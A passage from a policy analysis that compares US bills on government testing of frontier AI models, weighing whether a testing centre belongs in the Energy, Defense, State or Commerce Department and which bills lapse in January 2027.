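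Under such rules, the government could not have hidden from Congress its reasons for withdrawing Fable 5. It could still have acted before anyone tested the model, because a provisional order needs no technical assessment. It could also have tried to avoid the rules by giving a different reason, such as foreign access. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation judged the bill better than the June draft but still in need of "critical changes".

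### A mandatory programme in the Energy Department

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make testing compulsory. It calls for a secure programme to produce "data-driven options for managing emerging risks". The programme would be in the Energy Department, and the most powerful developers would have to submit their models to it before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would have 90 days to set it up, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The programme would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and developers who did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day.

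The Energy Department's advantages include national laboratories with supercomputers, secure buildings and scientists with security clearances. Its staff are also among the few people who can tell whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons would work. The sponsors of S. 3952 also chose the laboratories for classified tests.

But the department is not neutral, since it makes warheads and has orders to apply AI to national security. A compulsory programme would give it every powerful American model before public release. Unless the law barred the department from using submitted models for its own work, its weapons laboratories would have the kind of early access that the NSA now has to request, and might then prefer longer reviews.

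The department was withholding documents from its own nuclear safety board in 2026, which is another reason for caution. An AI tester there would need a head outside the weapons programme's chain of command and the ability to report directly to Congress.

Even so, the Energy Department's conflict of interest is probably narrower than the Pentagon's. Its weapons laboratories might want a model that can simulate materials or help design warheads, but they have less use for one that breaks into foreign networks than the NSA does. They would therefore have little reason to be lenient about Larch's attacks on water plants. The department's own interest is strongest in a model's knowledge of nuclear physics, which is also where it has the most expertise.

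### Energy, Defense, State or Commerce

Transformer reported that some lawmakers have discussed Defense and State, as well as Energy, as hosts for the centre. The Defense Department could offer the most knowledge of how attackers work, and it could give testers clearances without asking another department. But it is the largest buyer, and its leaders spent much of 2026 in court against one of the main developers. A tester there would need stronger protections than DOT&E's, which did not prevent cuts to DOT&E's staff.

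The State Department has no comparable arsenal and no industry to promote. It would also be a natural partner for the UK institute and for any international agreement on testing. But it lacks the Energy Department's laboratories, so its testers would have to borrow most of their equipment and many of their experts. Diplomats might also want to soften a finding about an ally's model, or delay one about a Chinese model until after a summit.

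The advantage of Commerce is that CAISI, its staff and its agreements with developers are already there. Moving it could mean losing months of testing while lawyers rewrote those agreements. The disadvantage is that the department has a duty to promote American business, and the bills would write part of that duty into CAISI's own mission. Under H.R. 9363, the centre would be asked to support continued American leadership in AI, and under the June draft it would also be asked to speed up AI adoption.

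H.R. 9363 would do little to settle the choice. It would allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study whether the centre should become a separate agency, and the study would consider only an agency within the Commerce Department.

A separate agency outside all four departments would avoid many of these conflicts, but it would start with no laboratories, few security clearances and no cabinet member to defend its budget. If Congress wants results within a year or two, keeping CAISI in Commerce and adding legal protections looks more practical. The Energy Department could lend secure facilities without controlling the conclusions.

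### What lapses in January 2027

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Bills that this Congress does not pass before it ends in January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

| Proposal | Who would test | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | A centre in NIST | The House science committee approved it on 25 June 2026. |
| S. 3952 | A centre in NIST, with joint testbeds | The Senate sent it to its commerce committee on 26 February 2026. |
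| Great American AI Act | A centre in the Commerce Department and private verifiers | The sponsors released a discussion draft in June 2026. |
| H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | The House sent it to committees on 23 July 2026. |
| S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | The Senate sent it to its commerce committee in September 2025. |

The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action on H.R. 9363 after the committee vote. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the House energy and commerce committee as the main committee for the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Others may follow, since Mills (2026) also mentions an American AI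 Security Act from September in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*.

Lapsing would set H.R. 9363 back the most, because the bill would lose its committee approval. A new committee could approve the same text quickly, but it would not have to. The Great American AI Act was a draft, so its sponsors can reuse it at any time. CAISI and the June executive order do not depend on these bills, so neither will lapse. If Congress does nothing, the NSA's director will keep the power to label models, and the commerce secretary will keep the power to reorganise CAISI.

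Congress might get around the deadline by attaching H.R. 9363 to this year's annual defence bill. It used the fiscal 2021 defence act to pass the AI law that H.R. 9363 would amend. The new bill would then not need a separate vote on the House floor, but this route would also involve the armed services committees, whose members may have their own views on how closely a civilian tester should work with the Pentagon.
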